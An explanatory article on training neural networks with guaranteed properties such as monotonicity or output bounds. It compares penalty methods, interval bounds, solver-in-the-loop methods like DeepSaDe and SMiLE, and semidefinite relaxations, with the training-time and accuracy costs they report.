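# What Guaranteed Properties Cost in Neural Network Training: Longer Optimisation and Poorer Fit

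## What it means to guarantee a property during training, and what it can cost

Constrained training methods fit a neural network to data while guaranteeing that the finished network has a stated property. A model that forecasts a household's spending might have to keep the total below the household's income. A credit model might not be allowed to lower its estimate of risk when an applicant's debts go up. Engineers look for such guarantees where one bad output could injure somebody or break a rule. The guarantees usually lengthen training, worsen the fit to the data, or both.

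Before 2017, researchers had hardly tried hard constraints on deep networks because the computation looked intractable. *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks* (Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua, 2017) showed that it was feasible, but the results were no better than those of methods that only discourage violations.

### The constrained problem

A neural network is a function f whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. Unconstrained training, the standard form of deep learning, starts from random weights and a set of examples, each pairing an input x with a target y. A loss function scores the distance between output and target. Gradient descent works out, for a small batch of examples at a time, how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It then shifts every weight a little way downhill, and repeats this thousands of times. The aim is to

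minimise, over the weights, the average of loss(f(x), y) on the training examples.

Nothing in that aim limits the output on any particular input. Constrained training keeps the aim and adds a condition:

minimise the same average loss, subject to g(f(x), x) ≤ 0.

The function g turns the requirement into a number that is zero or negative exactly when the output is acceptable. For an upper limit c on the output, g is f(x) − c. In *DeepSaDe*, Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023) trained a network to predict five household expenses from 13 attributes. For one of their constraints, g is the sum of the five predictions minus the household's income, so g depends on the input as well as the output. A requirement that the output never fall as some input rises compares outputs at two points, so the condition is instead that the slope of f with respect to that input is never negative.

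### Three strengths of guarantee

The inequality means little unless we specify the inputs for which it must hold. The most demanding choice is every input in a region, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit on each feature. Goyal and colleagues suggest the smallest and largest values in the training data as natural limits. The guarantee then covers every household inside the box, including combinations of features that nobody has recorded, but not a household with a higher income than any in the data.

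Neighbourhood guarantees cover much less of the input space. Each applies only to inputs that differ from a chosen data point by at most some ε in each coordinate. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) uses both sorts of guarantee. For ACAS Xu, a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft, it considers safety properties that apply to every input meeting a stated precondition. For a network that reads handwritten digits, it proves robustness around 25 selected images, with ε = 0.01, and any other image would need its own proof.

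Properties of a whole region are harder to check and easy to misjudge by eye. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, give an example from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records for predicting reoffending. Four of its 13 features should only raise the score as they increase. They trained a network with a penalty on downward slopes. Around one record, the network behaved correctly when each of the four features varied alone, but an optimiser that could change the features together found a violation.

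An average guarantee requires only that the expected value of g over a data distribution is at most zero. Ninety-nine inputs with g = −1 and one with g = 99 satisfy it, because their average is zero. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Everywhere Learning* that an average constraint does not limit how often violations occur or how large they are on single inputs. Several constraints can hold on average even if no part of the input space satisfies all of them.

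A stricter statistical version requires the inequality to hold at almost every point of the distribution. From a finite sample, though, a learner can guarantee this only with high probability, and only on a set of inputs that contains at least 1 − ε of the distribution. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) proved in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* that learning under such constraints takes essentially no more data than unconstrained learning. Both need a number of examples that grows as (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where d measures the richness of the class of functions, ε is the tolerated error and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. Their theorem bounds the learner's loss only from above. Boero and colleagues also require the loss to be close to the true constrained optimum from below. Under that definition the usual conditions are no longer sufficient, because a rare region can strongly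 affect the best achievable loss and still be missing from the sample. Neither theory makes the computation easy. Chamon and Ribeiro note that even finding neural network weights that satisfy the constraints may be hard.

### Why a penalty gives no guarantee

The simplest way to use a requirement in training is to add a penalty, or soft constraint, to the loss. Training then minimises the average loss plus λ times the amount of violation, where λ is a fixed coefficient. It can settle on network weights that still violate the requirement if the gain in fit outweighs the penalty. The penalty also measures violation only at sampled inputs, whereas regions and neighbourhoods contain infinitely many others. Even the average violation has no set limit, because λ only determines how heavily violation counts relative to the loss. For some problems, no value of λ recovers the constrained solution,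 as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) show in *Position*.

Goyal and colleagues measured the gap between complying with a property on samples and guaranteeing it. On the household task, a network trained with a penalty complied on 93.5% of instances. A verifier, a program that tries to prove a property or find a counterexample, then searched within 0.1 of each data point, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1. It found violations near 97% of the points. On a task of sorting songs by genre, where any Beatles song had to count as rock or pop, two penalty methods each achieved 99.97% compliance, but the verifier found violations near 42% and 29% of the points. The gap was far smaller on a loan task, with 100% compliance and violations near 0.2% of the points. Goyal and colleagues give no results for an unconstrained network on these three tasks. On a fourth, where the labels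 for four handwritten digits had to sum to more than 10, the unconstrained network complied on 88.0% of instances.

Liu and colleagues had a milder form of the same problem. They penalised negative slopes at 1,024 new random points in every training step, which covered the input region well over a whole run. The lowest slope was still always slightly below zero until they introduced a small constant into the penalty. Min and Azizan (2024) add in *HardNet* that penalties are least reliable on inputs far from the training data, where safety-critical uses may need them most.

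### Interval bounds and why they are loose

Checking inputs one at a time cannot prove a property over a whole region. The alternative that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which passes a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and adds a constant. Its lowest possible value comes from the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. Swapping the limits gives the highest possible value. Most networks then apply an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Since ReLU never decreases, applying it to the two limits gives valid limits for the result, which become the input limits of the next layer. If the upper limit on the final output is below c, every input in the box satisfies f(x) ≤ c.

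The whole calculation takes little compute. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) puts it at four evaluations of the network, while the number needed for bounds built from linear functions grows with the dimension of the problem.

Interval arithmetic is fast, but its bounds are loose. For x in [−1, 1], it puts x − x in [−2, 2], although the true answer is always 0, because it treats the two occurrences of x as separate quantities. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) discusses this effect, which is usually called the dependency problem.

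Interval arithmetic can overestimate the output range of even a small network. Suppose one hidden neuron computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum, which equals |x|. For x in [−1, 1], the output never exceeds 1. But interval arithmetic bounds each hidden neuron separately, and each can reach 1, so it gives an upper limit of 2. It therefore cannot prove that the output stays below 1.5, although it does. The excess compounds in deeper networks because each layer starts from limits that are already too wide, as *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains.

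Tighter bounds are possible but take more computation. Splitting the range of x at zero removes all the looseness in the example, since one of the two hidden neurons stays at 0 on each half and the upper limit falls to 1. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) uses this kind of splitting, but halving the range of each of ten inputs produces 1,024 boxes. Another method carries formulas in the input variables through the layers instead of numbers, so that x − x cancels. Finding the tightest possible interval is generally intractable, according to *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026), so every practical method is a compromise between accuracy and running time.

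Better training cannot completely remove the looseness of interval bounds. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove. Interval bounds can still be useful, since a user may care about a different specification. But a method that accepts a network only when interval bounds prove the required property will sometimes reject a network that has it.

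### Where the time goes

The total time of constrained training breaks down as follows:

total time = (tuning runs × steps per run × time per step) + final verification + retraining after failed proofs.

The items in the bracket multiply, so modest increases in each can make training much longer. A method that needs three times as many runs, twice as many steps and four times as long per step takes 24 times as long as unconstrained training, excluding any time spent on proof.

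Papers often report the time of a single run, so tuning runs are easy to overlook. Ramirez and colleagues describe a search for a penalty weight that would leave about half of a network's parameters in use. The search took seven complete training runs, two to find a range containing the right weight and five to narrow it. A heavy constraint can also increase the number of steps, because it may force each step to be smaller. Liu and colleagues found that their default learning rate, which sets the size of each step, could make training fail when the penalty was large, so they lowered it until training succeeded.

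Time per step depends mostly on the work of enforcing the constraint. On the task with four digits, Goyal and colleagues' unconstrained network trained in 3,215 seconds (about 54 minutes). Their constrained method, which calls a logical solver during training, took 227,928 seconds (about 63 hours), or about 71 times as long.

Guaranteeing a property adds a final verification step that unconstrained training does not have. Liu and colleagues verify monotonicity with mixed integer programming, an exact search in which each ReLU neuron adds a variable that is either 0 or 1. For a two-layer network with 100 neurons in the first layer, the proof took under four seconds on a machine with 48 cores. They consider an exact solution impractical with around 1,000 such variables, although a solver that stops early may still return a bound good enough for the proof. When the proof fails, they multiply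 the penalty weight by ten, then train and verify again. Updating a network in service also adds verification work, because a proof applies to one fixed set of weights. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* deals with how to retrain a network on new data without losing its existing proofs.

Few methods have all of these drawbacks. In *Integration between constrained optimization and deep networks*, Bizzarri, Fraccaroli and colleagues (2024) repeat an existing list of four ways to handle constraints in optimisation. An optimiser can reject candidates that break the constraint, penalise them, repair them, or search only among candidates that satisfy it. In network training, rejection requires time for proofs and repeated runs, while repair adds work to each step. Searching only among valid candidates can remove the need for a final proof, but it may exclude good networks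 and so lead to a poorer fit.

### Where the fit goes

Guaranteeing a property can worsen the fit. For example, if a network's output must never fall as its input rises, the network cannot exactly fit targets of 0, 3 and 1 at inputs 0, 1 and 2.

| Model | Outputs at x = 0, 1, 2 | Mean squared error | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0, 3, 1 | 0 | – |
| Best non-decreasing fit | 0, 2, 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 (intrinsic) |
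| Best fit when each rise is also at most 1 | 0.667, 1.667, 1.667 | 0.889 | 0.222 (conservatism) |
| Training stops early | 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.917 | 0.028 (optimisation) |

The unconstrained model matches every target, but it breaks the rule by dropping from 3 to 1. The best non-decreasing fit predicts 2 for both of the last two targets. It misses each by 1, so the mean squared error is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.667. This error is the intrinsic loss of fit. It comes from a conflict between the data and the property, and no method that enforces the property can avoid it. The loss is zero when the data already have the property.

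Suppose next that the method can guarantee the property only for functions that rise by at most 1 from each input to the next. The fit 0, 2, 2 is non-decreasing, but its first rise is 2, so the method rules it out. The best remaining fit lifts the first output to 0.667 and lowers the other two to 1.667, which raises the error by 0.222 to 0.889. That increase is the loss of fit from conservatism. In real networks, loose interval bounds cause this loss, and shortcuts in verification can too. To handle deep networks, Liu and colleagues check them in blocks of two layers and require every block to be monotone. This check would reject two decreasing blocks in a row, even though together they make an increasing function. Min and Azizan also warn that hard constraints can reduce what a network can represent, and they designed HardNet to avoid this.

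The last 0.028 is the loss of fit from optimisation. Training stops at 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, short of the best fit that the method allows, and a longer run might recover the difference. *A Survey on Large-scale Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same link between time and fit for learning in general. It splits the error that remains after a fixed time budget into approximation error, from the limits of the class of functions; estimation error, from the use of a finite sample; and optimisation error. The table divides approximation error between the property itself and the method that enforces it. It omits estimation error because all its figures concern the training data.

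Nobody can measure the three parts exactly in a real network, because the best constrained fit is unknown, but experiments can narrow them down. If a longer run or a better optimiser lowers the training error, part of the loss in fit came from optimisation. If a method with tighter bounds reaches a lower error under the same constraint, the original method was probably too conservative. The error that remains after both changes is at best an upper estimate of the intrinsic part.

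### Telling underfitting from overfitting

Lecture notes from IIT Kharagpur define underfitting as failing to reach a sufficiently low error on the training set, and overfitting as too large a gap between training error and test error. For a constrained network, the natural benchmark for "sufficiently low" is the training error of an unconstrained network of the same size.

Test error alone does not show whether a network is underfitting or overfitting. Suppose an unconstrained network gets 2% of its training examples and 10% of its test examples wrong. A constrained network with error rates of 9% and 12% underfits. Another constrained network, with error rates of 2% and 12%, fits the training data as well as the unconstrained one but overfits slightly more. The constrained networks have the same test error, but a larger network, longer training or a less conservative method may help the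 first, whereas the second needs more data or stronger regularisation.

A model with higher training error can still be more accurate in practice. If the true values in the small example were 0, 2 and 2, and measurement noise had moved the last two targets to 3 and 1, the non-decreasing fit would match the true values exactly. The unconstrained model would have an error of 0.667 against them. Liu and colleagues expect monotonicity to improve accuracy when the property holds in the real world.

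A fair comparison therefore needs both networks' training and test errors, all measured with the plain loss. A training loss that includes a penalty, or a worst-case loss over perturbed inputs, will be higher even when the fit is no worse. The choice of test examples also matters. Goyal and colleagues score predictions only on instances whose true label obeys the constraint, so their accuracy figures exclude the clearest cases of intrinsic loss.

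## Training with a constraint solver in the loop

A verifier that runs only at the end of training may reject the network, which then needs retraining. Some methods instead run a solver inside the training loop, so the network is already proven to meet its constraints when training ends. Exact solvers work poorly on deep networks, so these methods differ mainly in how much of the network the solver has to handle. In DeepSaDe, by Goyal and colleagues, the solver handles only the last layer. In SMiLE, a framework from the University of Bologna, it handles the last layer and a small attachment. Soletskyi and Dalrymple (2024), in *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds*, keep every layer but replace the exact problem with a relaxation, an easier problem whose answer is a safe bound.

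### Satisfiability solving

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make it true. For example, setting a to false makes "not a, or b" true. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends this to formulas about other things, such as real numbers. Given "a + b > 3 and b < 1", an SMT solver might return a = 3 and b = 0.5. If no values satisfy the formula, a solver that runs to completion proves that none exist.

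MaxSMT adds soft constraints to the hard constraints of SMT. The solver must satisfy every hard constraint and as many soft constraints as it can. This resembles constrained training, where the network must satisfy the property even though it may then fail to fit some training examples.

Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel first used the idea in SaDe, which trains linear models. The solver's unknowns are the model's weights, and the property is a hard constraint. Each training example supplies several soft constraints. In regression, these require the prediction to lie within a distance e of the target, for one or more values of e. In classification, they require the score to clear a threshold on the correct side of zero. Satisfying more of the soft constraints generally means a lower loss.

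SaDe solves a MaxSMT problem for every batch. It restricts the search to a small box that extends from the current weights by a fixed maximum step in the direction gradient descent would take. Training starts from a model that has the property, and each solution has it too, so a penalty for violations would be zero throughout.

The same procedure does not work for a whole neural network because the soft constraints would contain the network's full formula. This formula is highly non-linear in the network's weights, and current SMT solvers cannot handle such formulas.

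### How DeepSaDe divides the work

Most networks end in a linear layer. With the earlier layers fixed, this layer is a linear model whose inputs are the penultimate layer's outputs. DeepSaDe therefore trains the earlier layers by gradient descent and the last layer by MaxSMT.

The guarantee has to cover every input in a region, not only the current batch. Interval arithmetic turns the limits on the inputs into limits on each neuron in the penultimate layer, and these limits form a box. Every permitted input produces a point inside this box, so the solver guarantees the property for all permitted inputs by requiring it to hold at every point of the box.

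Suppose a network has a single penultimate neuron z, bounded between 0 and 2, and an output wz + b that must not exceed 3. Because the output is linear in z, the solver only has to enforce the limit at z = 0 and z = 2, which gives b ≤ 3 and 2w + b ≤ 3. If one training example has z = 1 and target 2, and another has z = 2 and target 4, the solver can choose w = 1 and b = 1. This matches the first target exactly but gives 3 for the second, the highest output the constraint allows.

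The household constraint also depends on income, which the penultimate layer may not contain in a recognisable form. DeepSaDe therefore adds skip connections that copy only the input features in the constraint, unchanged, to the penultimate layer.

For each batch, training goes through these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, and the interval limits for the current earlier layers.
2. Try a fixed number of new last layers along the downhill direction, starting with the largest change. Accept the first that meets the constraint.
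3. If none does, solve the MaxSMT problem in the box around the current last layer.
4. If that box contains no solution, leave the network alone and randomly flip the signs of the last layer's gradient for the next batch.
5. If there is a solution, score the network on a validation set and save it if it is the best so far. Then update the earlier layers by gradient descent.

Step 2 saves time because checking a given last layer is faster than searching for one. In step 5, DeepSaDe protects the guarantee by saving the network before updating the earlier layers. That update changes the penultimate values and their limits, so the network may break the constraint until the solver has adjusted the last layer again.

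### DeepSaDe's training time

Goyal and colleagues ran tests on five tasks. Three were the household, song and digit tasks. In the fourth, the network approved or refused loans, and had to refuse anyone with a salary below $5,000 and no credit history. In the fifth, it predicted how a person would rank four kinds of sushi from their ranking of six others, and its answer had to be a coherent order. The networks were small, with three hidden layers each.

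| Task (examples; hidden layer sizes) | Unconstrained | Penalty | DeepSaDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending (41,417; 50, 50, 14) | not reported | error 30.50; 227 s | error 38.36; 102,341 s |
| Loans (492; 50, 30, 10) | not reported | 80.17% and 80.04%; 45 s each | 80.04%; 447 s |
| Song genres (793; 50, 30, 10) | not reported | 82.53% and 76.51%; 101 s and 196 s | 80.11%; 6,580 s |
| Four digits (20,000; 50, 50, 10) | 23.94%; 3,215 s | not reported | 6.62%; 227,928 s |
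| Sushi ranking (4,926; 25, 25, 10) | 0.01%; 48 s | 4.06%; 298 s | 11.08%; 17,586 s |

The household figures are mean squared errors, so lower is better. The loan and song figures are ordinary accuracy, and each of those two tasks has two penalty methods. The digit and sushi figures are the percentage of examples for which the whole answer was right.

DeepSaDe took between 10 and about 450 times as long to train as the penalty or unconstrained baselines, which Goyal and colleagues attribute to the MaxSMT problems. The gap per step can be even wider, because DeepSaDe often ran for fewer epochs (passes through the data). On the household task, it ran for 5 epochs and the penalty method ran for 10. With batches of five examples, that works out to about 3.5 seconds per batch for DeepSaDe and 4 milliseconds for the penalty method. The last layer in that task has only about 75 weights.

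Goyal and colleagues accept long training times when the constraint is essential. They argue that a vehicle controller with guaranteed safety that takes a week to train is worth more than one without the guarantee that takes a few hours. To save time, they suggest using an incomplete solver, which could look for a good solution without proving that it satisfies as many soft constraints as possible. They also suggest that tighter limits on the penultimate layer might make training more efficient, although these limits take longer to compute.

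### Why DeepSaDe fits less well

Goyal and colleagues write that a hard constraint confines the search to weights that guarantee the property, which can make predictions worse. They do not call this underfitting. DeepSaDe's error on the household data was slightly worse than with a penalty, and the differences on loans and songs were not statistically significant. On digits, it did worse than the unconstrained network on every measure. These results are on held-out data, so they do not show how much of the gap was already present in training.

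Of the 41,417 household records, 35,317 break the income limit or a second constraint, which caps spending on going out at 5% of income. A network that satisfies both constraints cannot fit those records exactly, so the intrinsic loss on the full data must be large. The reported errors exclude these records, but the networks still train on them.

The drop from 23.94% to 6.62% in the digit experiment must come from DeepSaDe's conservatism, its optimisation or both. Intrinsic loss cannot be the cause, because none of the 20,000 examples breaks the constraint. A flexible enough function could match all of them and still keep the sum of the labels above 10 everywhere.

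It is conservative mainly because of the interval limits, which Goyal and colleagues describe as very wide. Suppose z in the small example never exceeds 1, but its calculated upper limit is still 2. With targets of 1 at z = 0 and 3 at z = 1, the choice w = 2 and b = 1 fits perfectly and never exceeds 3. The solver rejects this choice because the output would be 5 at z = 2, even though no input produces that value of z.

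Skip connections make it possible to express constraints on the input, but the box treats each copied feature as independent of the other neurons. In the household task, the solver therefore has to allow for the lowest income occurring together with the values that predict the highest spending. If the lowest income is zero, the learned neurons and the constant can only reduce the predicted total from a fixed share of income. This conservatism further worsens the fit.

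Other design choices make the optimisation worse. The soft constraints only approximate the loss. For household spending, Goyal and colleagues used a single tolerance of 0.1, so a miss of 0.11 counts the same as a miss of 10. The gradient steps on the earlier layers ignore the constraint, and the next solution for the last layer may have to undo some of their benefit. The maximum step size keeps each solution close to the previous one. The random sign flips restart training when it gets stuck, but Goyal and colleagues concede that they may slightly reduce predictive performance.

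DeepSaDe's apparent success on the sushi task is measured against very weak baselines. The network makes 16 yes-or-no predictions, one for each pairing of a sushi with a position, and exactly four should be yes. A network that always predicted no would get 75% of them right. The unconstrained network got 75.69% right and almost never produced a coherent order.

DeepSaDe's 11.08% is less impressive than it looks, because its constraint forces the network to predict the same order for everybody. The constraint applies throughout a continuous box, and the outputs change continuously across it. To switch from one order to another, at least two positive outputs would have to turn negative at the same point where two others turned positive. All four would be zero there, which counts as no, so the order would be incoherent, which the constraint forbids. Picking one of the 24 orders at random would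 be right about 4% of the time, and picking a popular one would do better.

The data contain no incoherent orders, so the conflict comes from the region over which the constraint applies. Real inputs in this task contain only zeros and ones. A guarantee limited to those inputs would allow different predictions for different people.

### SMiLE: clipping the network to a simple box

DeepSaDe derives its loose limits on the penultimate layer from the earlier layers. *SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) imposes limits instead. Two auxiliary models, much simpler than the backbone (the network up to the penultimate layer), take the same input and compute a lower and an upper limit for each penultimate value. If the backbone produces a value outside those limits, the network replaces it with the nearer limit before passing it to the last layer.

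For example, if the limits for some input are 0 and 2 and the backbone produces 5, the last layer receives 2. The last layer can never receive anything outside the box, so the solver can ignore the backbone and check only the auxiliary models and the last layer. Further training of the backbone cannot invalidate a proof, provided these simpler parts stay the same.

The solver looks for a counterexample, which is a permitted input and a point in its box for which the last layer's output violates the property. If none exists, the network has the property. The check takes polynomial time when the auxiliary models are linear and the property consists of linear inequalities. The backbone can have any depth and can even be a recurrent network, which many verifiers do not support.

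This check is conservative because the backbone may never produce the offending point for that input. In his doctoral thesis, *SMILE*, Francobaldi (2026) measured how often this happens by training two-input networks without enforcing any property, then checking ten properties on each. About 15% of the counterexamples were false, meaning that the actual network satisfied the property at that input.

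The looseness came partly from training. The loss initially had no term for the width of the box, and the auxiliary models moved apart because a wider box interferes less with the backbone. Adding such a term brought the share of false counterexamples below 2% for the two most effective versions. The validation loss fell at much the same rate as before, except that it fell slightly more slowly with one version on the smallest backbone.

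The approximate check always finished within the 300-second time limit, and its running time did not depend on the backbone. But an exact check of only the backbone and last layer became intractable even for medium-sized backbones, and the largest backbone had only 72 ReLU neurons.

### Repairing a network from its counterexamples

A verifier normally shows that a network violates a property without showing how to correct it. Francobaldi and Lombardi use each counterexample to repair the network's last layer. They look for the smallest change to that layer's weights, measured by the sum of squared changes, that makes the counterexample's output satisfy the property.

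Suppose the output is wz + b, with w = 1 and b = 1, and it must not exceed 2.5. The solver finds a counterexample at z = 2, where the output is 3. The smallest repair is w = 0.8 and b = 0.9, which lowers that output to exactly 2.5. The repair also changes predictions that were already acceptable, such as the output at z = 1, which falls from 2 to 1.7. Further training has to recover any lost accuracy.

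One repair may leave other violations or create new ones, so the method runs a round of search and repair after every gradient step. Once ordinary training has converged, the method repeats these rounds until the solver finds no counterexample or the attempts reach a set limit. Weak counterexamples would make this very slow, so the solver looks for the one whose output needs the largest correction.

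Francobaldi and Lombardi have no proof that the process will finish, but it finished for every network in their experiments. The method needed to keep only the latest counterexample for linear inequalities, but the last ten for a classifier that must never assign certain pairs of labels together. The repair problem is also harder for the classifier, because each label is either on or off and the solver has to choose which one to remove.

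Each network's fit was compared with that of an "oracle", which takes the correct answers and changes them just enough to satisfy the property. No model that satisfies the property can score higher than the oracle, so the gap between the oracle's score and a perfect score indicates how much fit is lost to the property itself. On synthetic tasks with randomly generated properties, this gap grew as the properties became harder to satisfy. On 25 real time series, where a property limited the jump between successive predictions, the gap was almost zero.

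SMLE usually fit the data nearly as well as the alternatives. Its average R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, was between 0.81 and 0.82 on the synthetic tasks and between 0.95 and 0.96 on the time series. Francobaldi and Lombardi did not include a network trained on the original data without enforcement. Their nearest equivalent was a network trained normally on corrected labels. On the synthetic tasks, this network sometimes scored higher than the oracle, which is possible only by breaking the property. In the worst cases, it broke the property on more than half of the test examples.

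*SMLE* gives no training times and describes the computational burden as noticeable but manageable. Its trained network takes about twice as long per prediction as the ordinary one. Correcting an ordinary network's outputs one by one also guarantees the property, but for incompatible labels it could make prediction about 8,000 times slower.

### Properties that compare two inputs

The original SMLE handles properties that concern one input at a time. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) extends it to properties that compare two inputs: if the inputs differ by no more than a set amount, the outputs must differ by no more than another set amount. Depending on the limits chosen, this can express robustness, monotonicity or a fairness requirement that changing only a person's race must hardly change the prediction. *SMiLE* leaves constraints that tie an output directly to an input,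 such as keeping spending below income, to future work, though DeepSaDe can already handle them.

The original training procedure failed on these properties. The boxes were wide, and the solver could pair points from opposite corners. Repairing only the last layer then made that layer's output almost constant. The new procedure also adjusts the auxiliary models. It first trains all routes through the network to be accurate, so that the lower and upper limits do not cross. It then adds a penalty for the current counterexample and raises the penalty's weight while the violation persists. Finally, it repairs any remaining violations.

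The solver stops at the first counterexample it finds, because training does not need the worst one at every step. If it finds none within its time limit, it doubles the limit. Only the final proof requires a complete search. If that search runs out of time, the solver can still give an upper limit on the size of any violation.

To test robustness, Francobaldi and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was a zero. They compared an unconstrained network with networks trained using SMiLE and CROWN-IBP. CROWN-IBP is a certified training method that bounds the effect of changes around individual training images. δ is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

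| δ | Unconstrained: natural / certified accuracy | CROWN-IBP: natural / certified accuracy | SMiLE: natural / certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 99.60% / 0% | 100.00% / 99.90% | 98.80% / 97.57% |
| 0.050 | 99.60% / 0% | 99.70% / 99.20% | 97.87% / 94.33% |
| 0.100 | 99.60% / 0% | 99.60% / 99.00% | 95.87% / 90.57% |

At δ = 0.1, SMiLE made about ten times as many mistakes on unaltered images as the unconstrained network. About nine in ten digits are not zeros, so a classifier that always answered "not zero" would score around 90%. Under a standard attack at δ = 0.1, however, the unconstrained network's accuracy fell to 66.80%, compared with 92.17% for SMiLE.

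SMiLE took an average of 7,717 seconds to train, against 14,138 for CROWN-IBP. Francobaldi and colleagues give no training time for the unconstrained network. After training, SMiLE predicted and certified the whole test set in 0.03 seconds, while CROWN-IBP took 11.20 seconds. Certification with SMiLE is fast because the guarantee covers all inputs at once. Any attack within the limit can move the raw score by at most ε, so a score further than ε from zero cannot change sign.

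Much of SMiLE's loss of fit here must come from the proof being conservative. The robustness property covers every pair of sufficiently similar inputs, including two copies of the same image. Because the solver's check leaves out the backbone, it can place one copy at the bottom of the box and the other at the top. The proof therefore succeeds only if the output varies by at most ε across the box. This means the backbone can move the score by at most ε from the value at the box's lower corner, which the auxiliary model sets.

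In the digit experiment, the auxiliary models were linear functions of the pixels, and ε was between 0.75 and 1.25, so the final network was a linear classifier with a small correction from a deep convolutional network. Whenever the final network's score was far enough from zero to be certified, the linear part alone would have given the same answer.

Monotonicity rules out any correction by the backbone. Two copies of the same input must produce the same output wherever the solver places them in the box, so the output must be constant across the box. Apart from the solver's numerical tolerance, the lower auxiliary model therefore determines every prediction. In the monotonicity experiments, that model had one hidden layer of 32 neurons and the backbone had layers of up to 64, but a larger backbone could not have improved the guaranteed fit.

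Francobaldi and colleagues tested monotonicity on nine curves of the form x + α sin(ωx), which rise overall, though most dip in places. Every network reached zero violations. The researchers considered the fit acceptable even when the data broke monotonicity substantially, but they reported no unconstrained baseline for these curves. On three fairness datasets, covering reoffending, law school admission and crime rates, SMiLE roughly matched the accuracy of unconstrained networks while reducing the effect of race. Its auxiliary models for these datasets had a hidden layer of only four neurons, so a very simple model may have been enough.

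### Semidefinite bounds on the whole network

Soletskyi and Dalrymple wanted guarantees over regions too large to split into small boxes, such as all the safe states of a controlled system with many inputs. They chose the Adversarial Spheres dataset as a test because the region is large but the correct answer is simple. Its points lie on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere a point is on.

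A negative output means that the network assigns the point to the inner sphere. The safety property is that the output must not be positive anywhere in the ball of radius 1. A network with this property has perfect recall on the inner class, so it never misses a point from the inner sphere. Ordinary training can achieve a perfect score on sampled points and still leave positive outputs elsewhere in the ball, which are easy to find with an attack.

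To bound the output, Soletskyi and Dalrymple use a semidefinite relaxation that earlier researchers had developed for verification. It starts from an exact description of ReLU. The statement a = ReLU(x) is equivalent to three conditions:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, and a(a − x) = 0.

The last condition forces a to equal either 0 or x, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. Applied to every neuron, these conditions describe the network exactly, but the products in them make its highest output very hard to find.

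Let v be a list containing 1, the inputs and the values of all the hidden neurons, and let P be the matrix of products of every pair of entries in v. All the conditions are linear in the entries of P, so they are easy to handle. The difficulty is in requiring that P come from a single list. The relaxation drops that requirement and keeps only one consequence of it, that P is positive semidefinite. This means that the square of any weighted sum of the entries of v, when computed from P, is zero or more. Dropping a requirement cannot lower the maximum, so the result is a safe upper limit.

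This relaxation can give much tighter bounds than interval arithmetic. In the earlier example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 2, but the true maximum is 1. Let a and b be the outputs of the two neurons, and write a = x/2 + s. The condition a(a − x) = 0 becomes s² = x²/4, which is at most 1/4. Since (s − 1/2)² cannot be negative, s is at most s² + 1/4, and so at most 1/2. Writing b = −x/2 + t gives the same limit for t. The x/2 terms cancel, so a + b = s + t ≤ 1. This argument uses only the neuron conditions and the fact that squares are not negative. The relaxation keeps both, so its upper limit is exactly 1.

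The relaxation can protect only the inner class. It fills in the region between points, so a limit that holds everywhere on a sphere also holds throughout the ball inside it. Requiring outputs of at least zero on the outer sphere would require them on the inner sphere too. Together with the safety property, that would force the output to be zero throughout the inner ball.

### Training with ADMM

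Solving the relaxed problem completely after every change to the weights would take too long, so Soletskyi and Dalrymple use its dual, a companion minimisation problem in which any valid solution, not only the best, gives an upper limit on the output. They adjust the network and the dual solution together, minimising the classification loss while requiring that limit to be at most zero.

Their method is a form of ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers. It updates one group of variables at a time and uses Lagrange multipliers to bring the groups into agreement:

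1. Solve a system of linear equations for the dual variables.
2. Find the nearest positive semidefinite matrix by splitting the current matrix into its eigenvalues and setting the negative ones to zero.
3. Update the matrix of multipliers. Repeat from step 1 until the dual equations hold to within a tolerance.
4. Update the multiplier on the output limit, take one gradient step on the network's weights, and start again with the new network.

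Each pass takes O(n³) time, where n is roughly the number of inputs plus hidden neurons. For large n, doubling n makes each pass take about eight times as long. An ordinary gradient step on one example takes time proportional to the number of weights, which grows no faster than n². ADMM may also need many passes through the first three steps before it changes the network.

If the tolerance in step 3 is too large, the calculated bound does not approach the true semidefinite bound, and the network may be unsafe. If it is too small, the method uses up its passes on the dual problem and hardly trains the network. After training, Soletskyi and Dalrymple recompute the bound accurately with a standard solver.

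All their networks had two hidden layers, each with three times as many neurons as there were inputs. The largest had about 20,000 parameters. Recall on the inner class was perfect at every size.

| Inputs | Accuracy | Training time | Proof with the semidefinite bound | Proof with α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.918 | 35 s | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| 7 | 0.953 | 19 s | 0.6 s | 14.3 s |
| 8 | 0.934 | 22 s | 3 s | 106 s |
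| 9 | 0.930 | 22 s | 2.4 s | 508 s |
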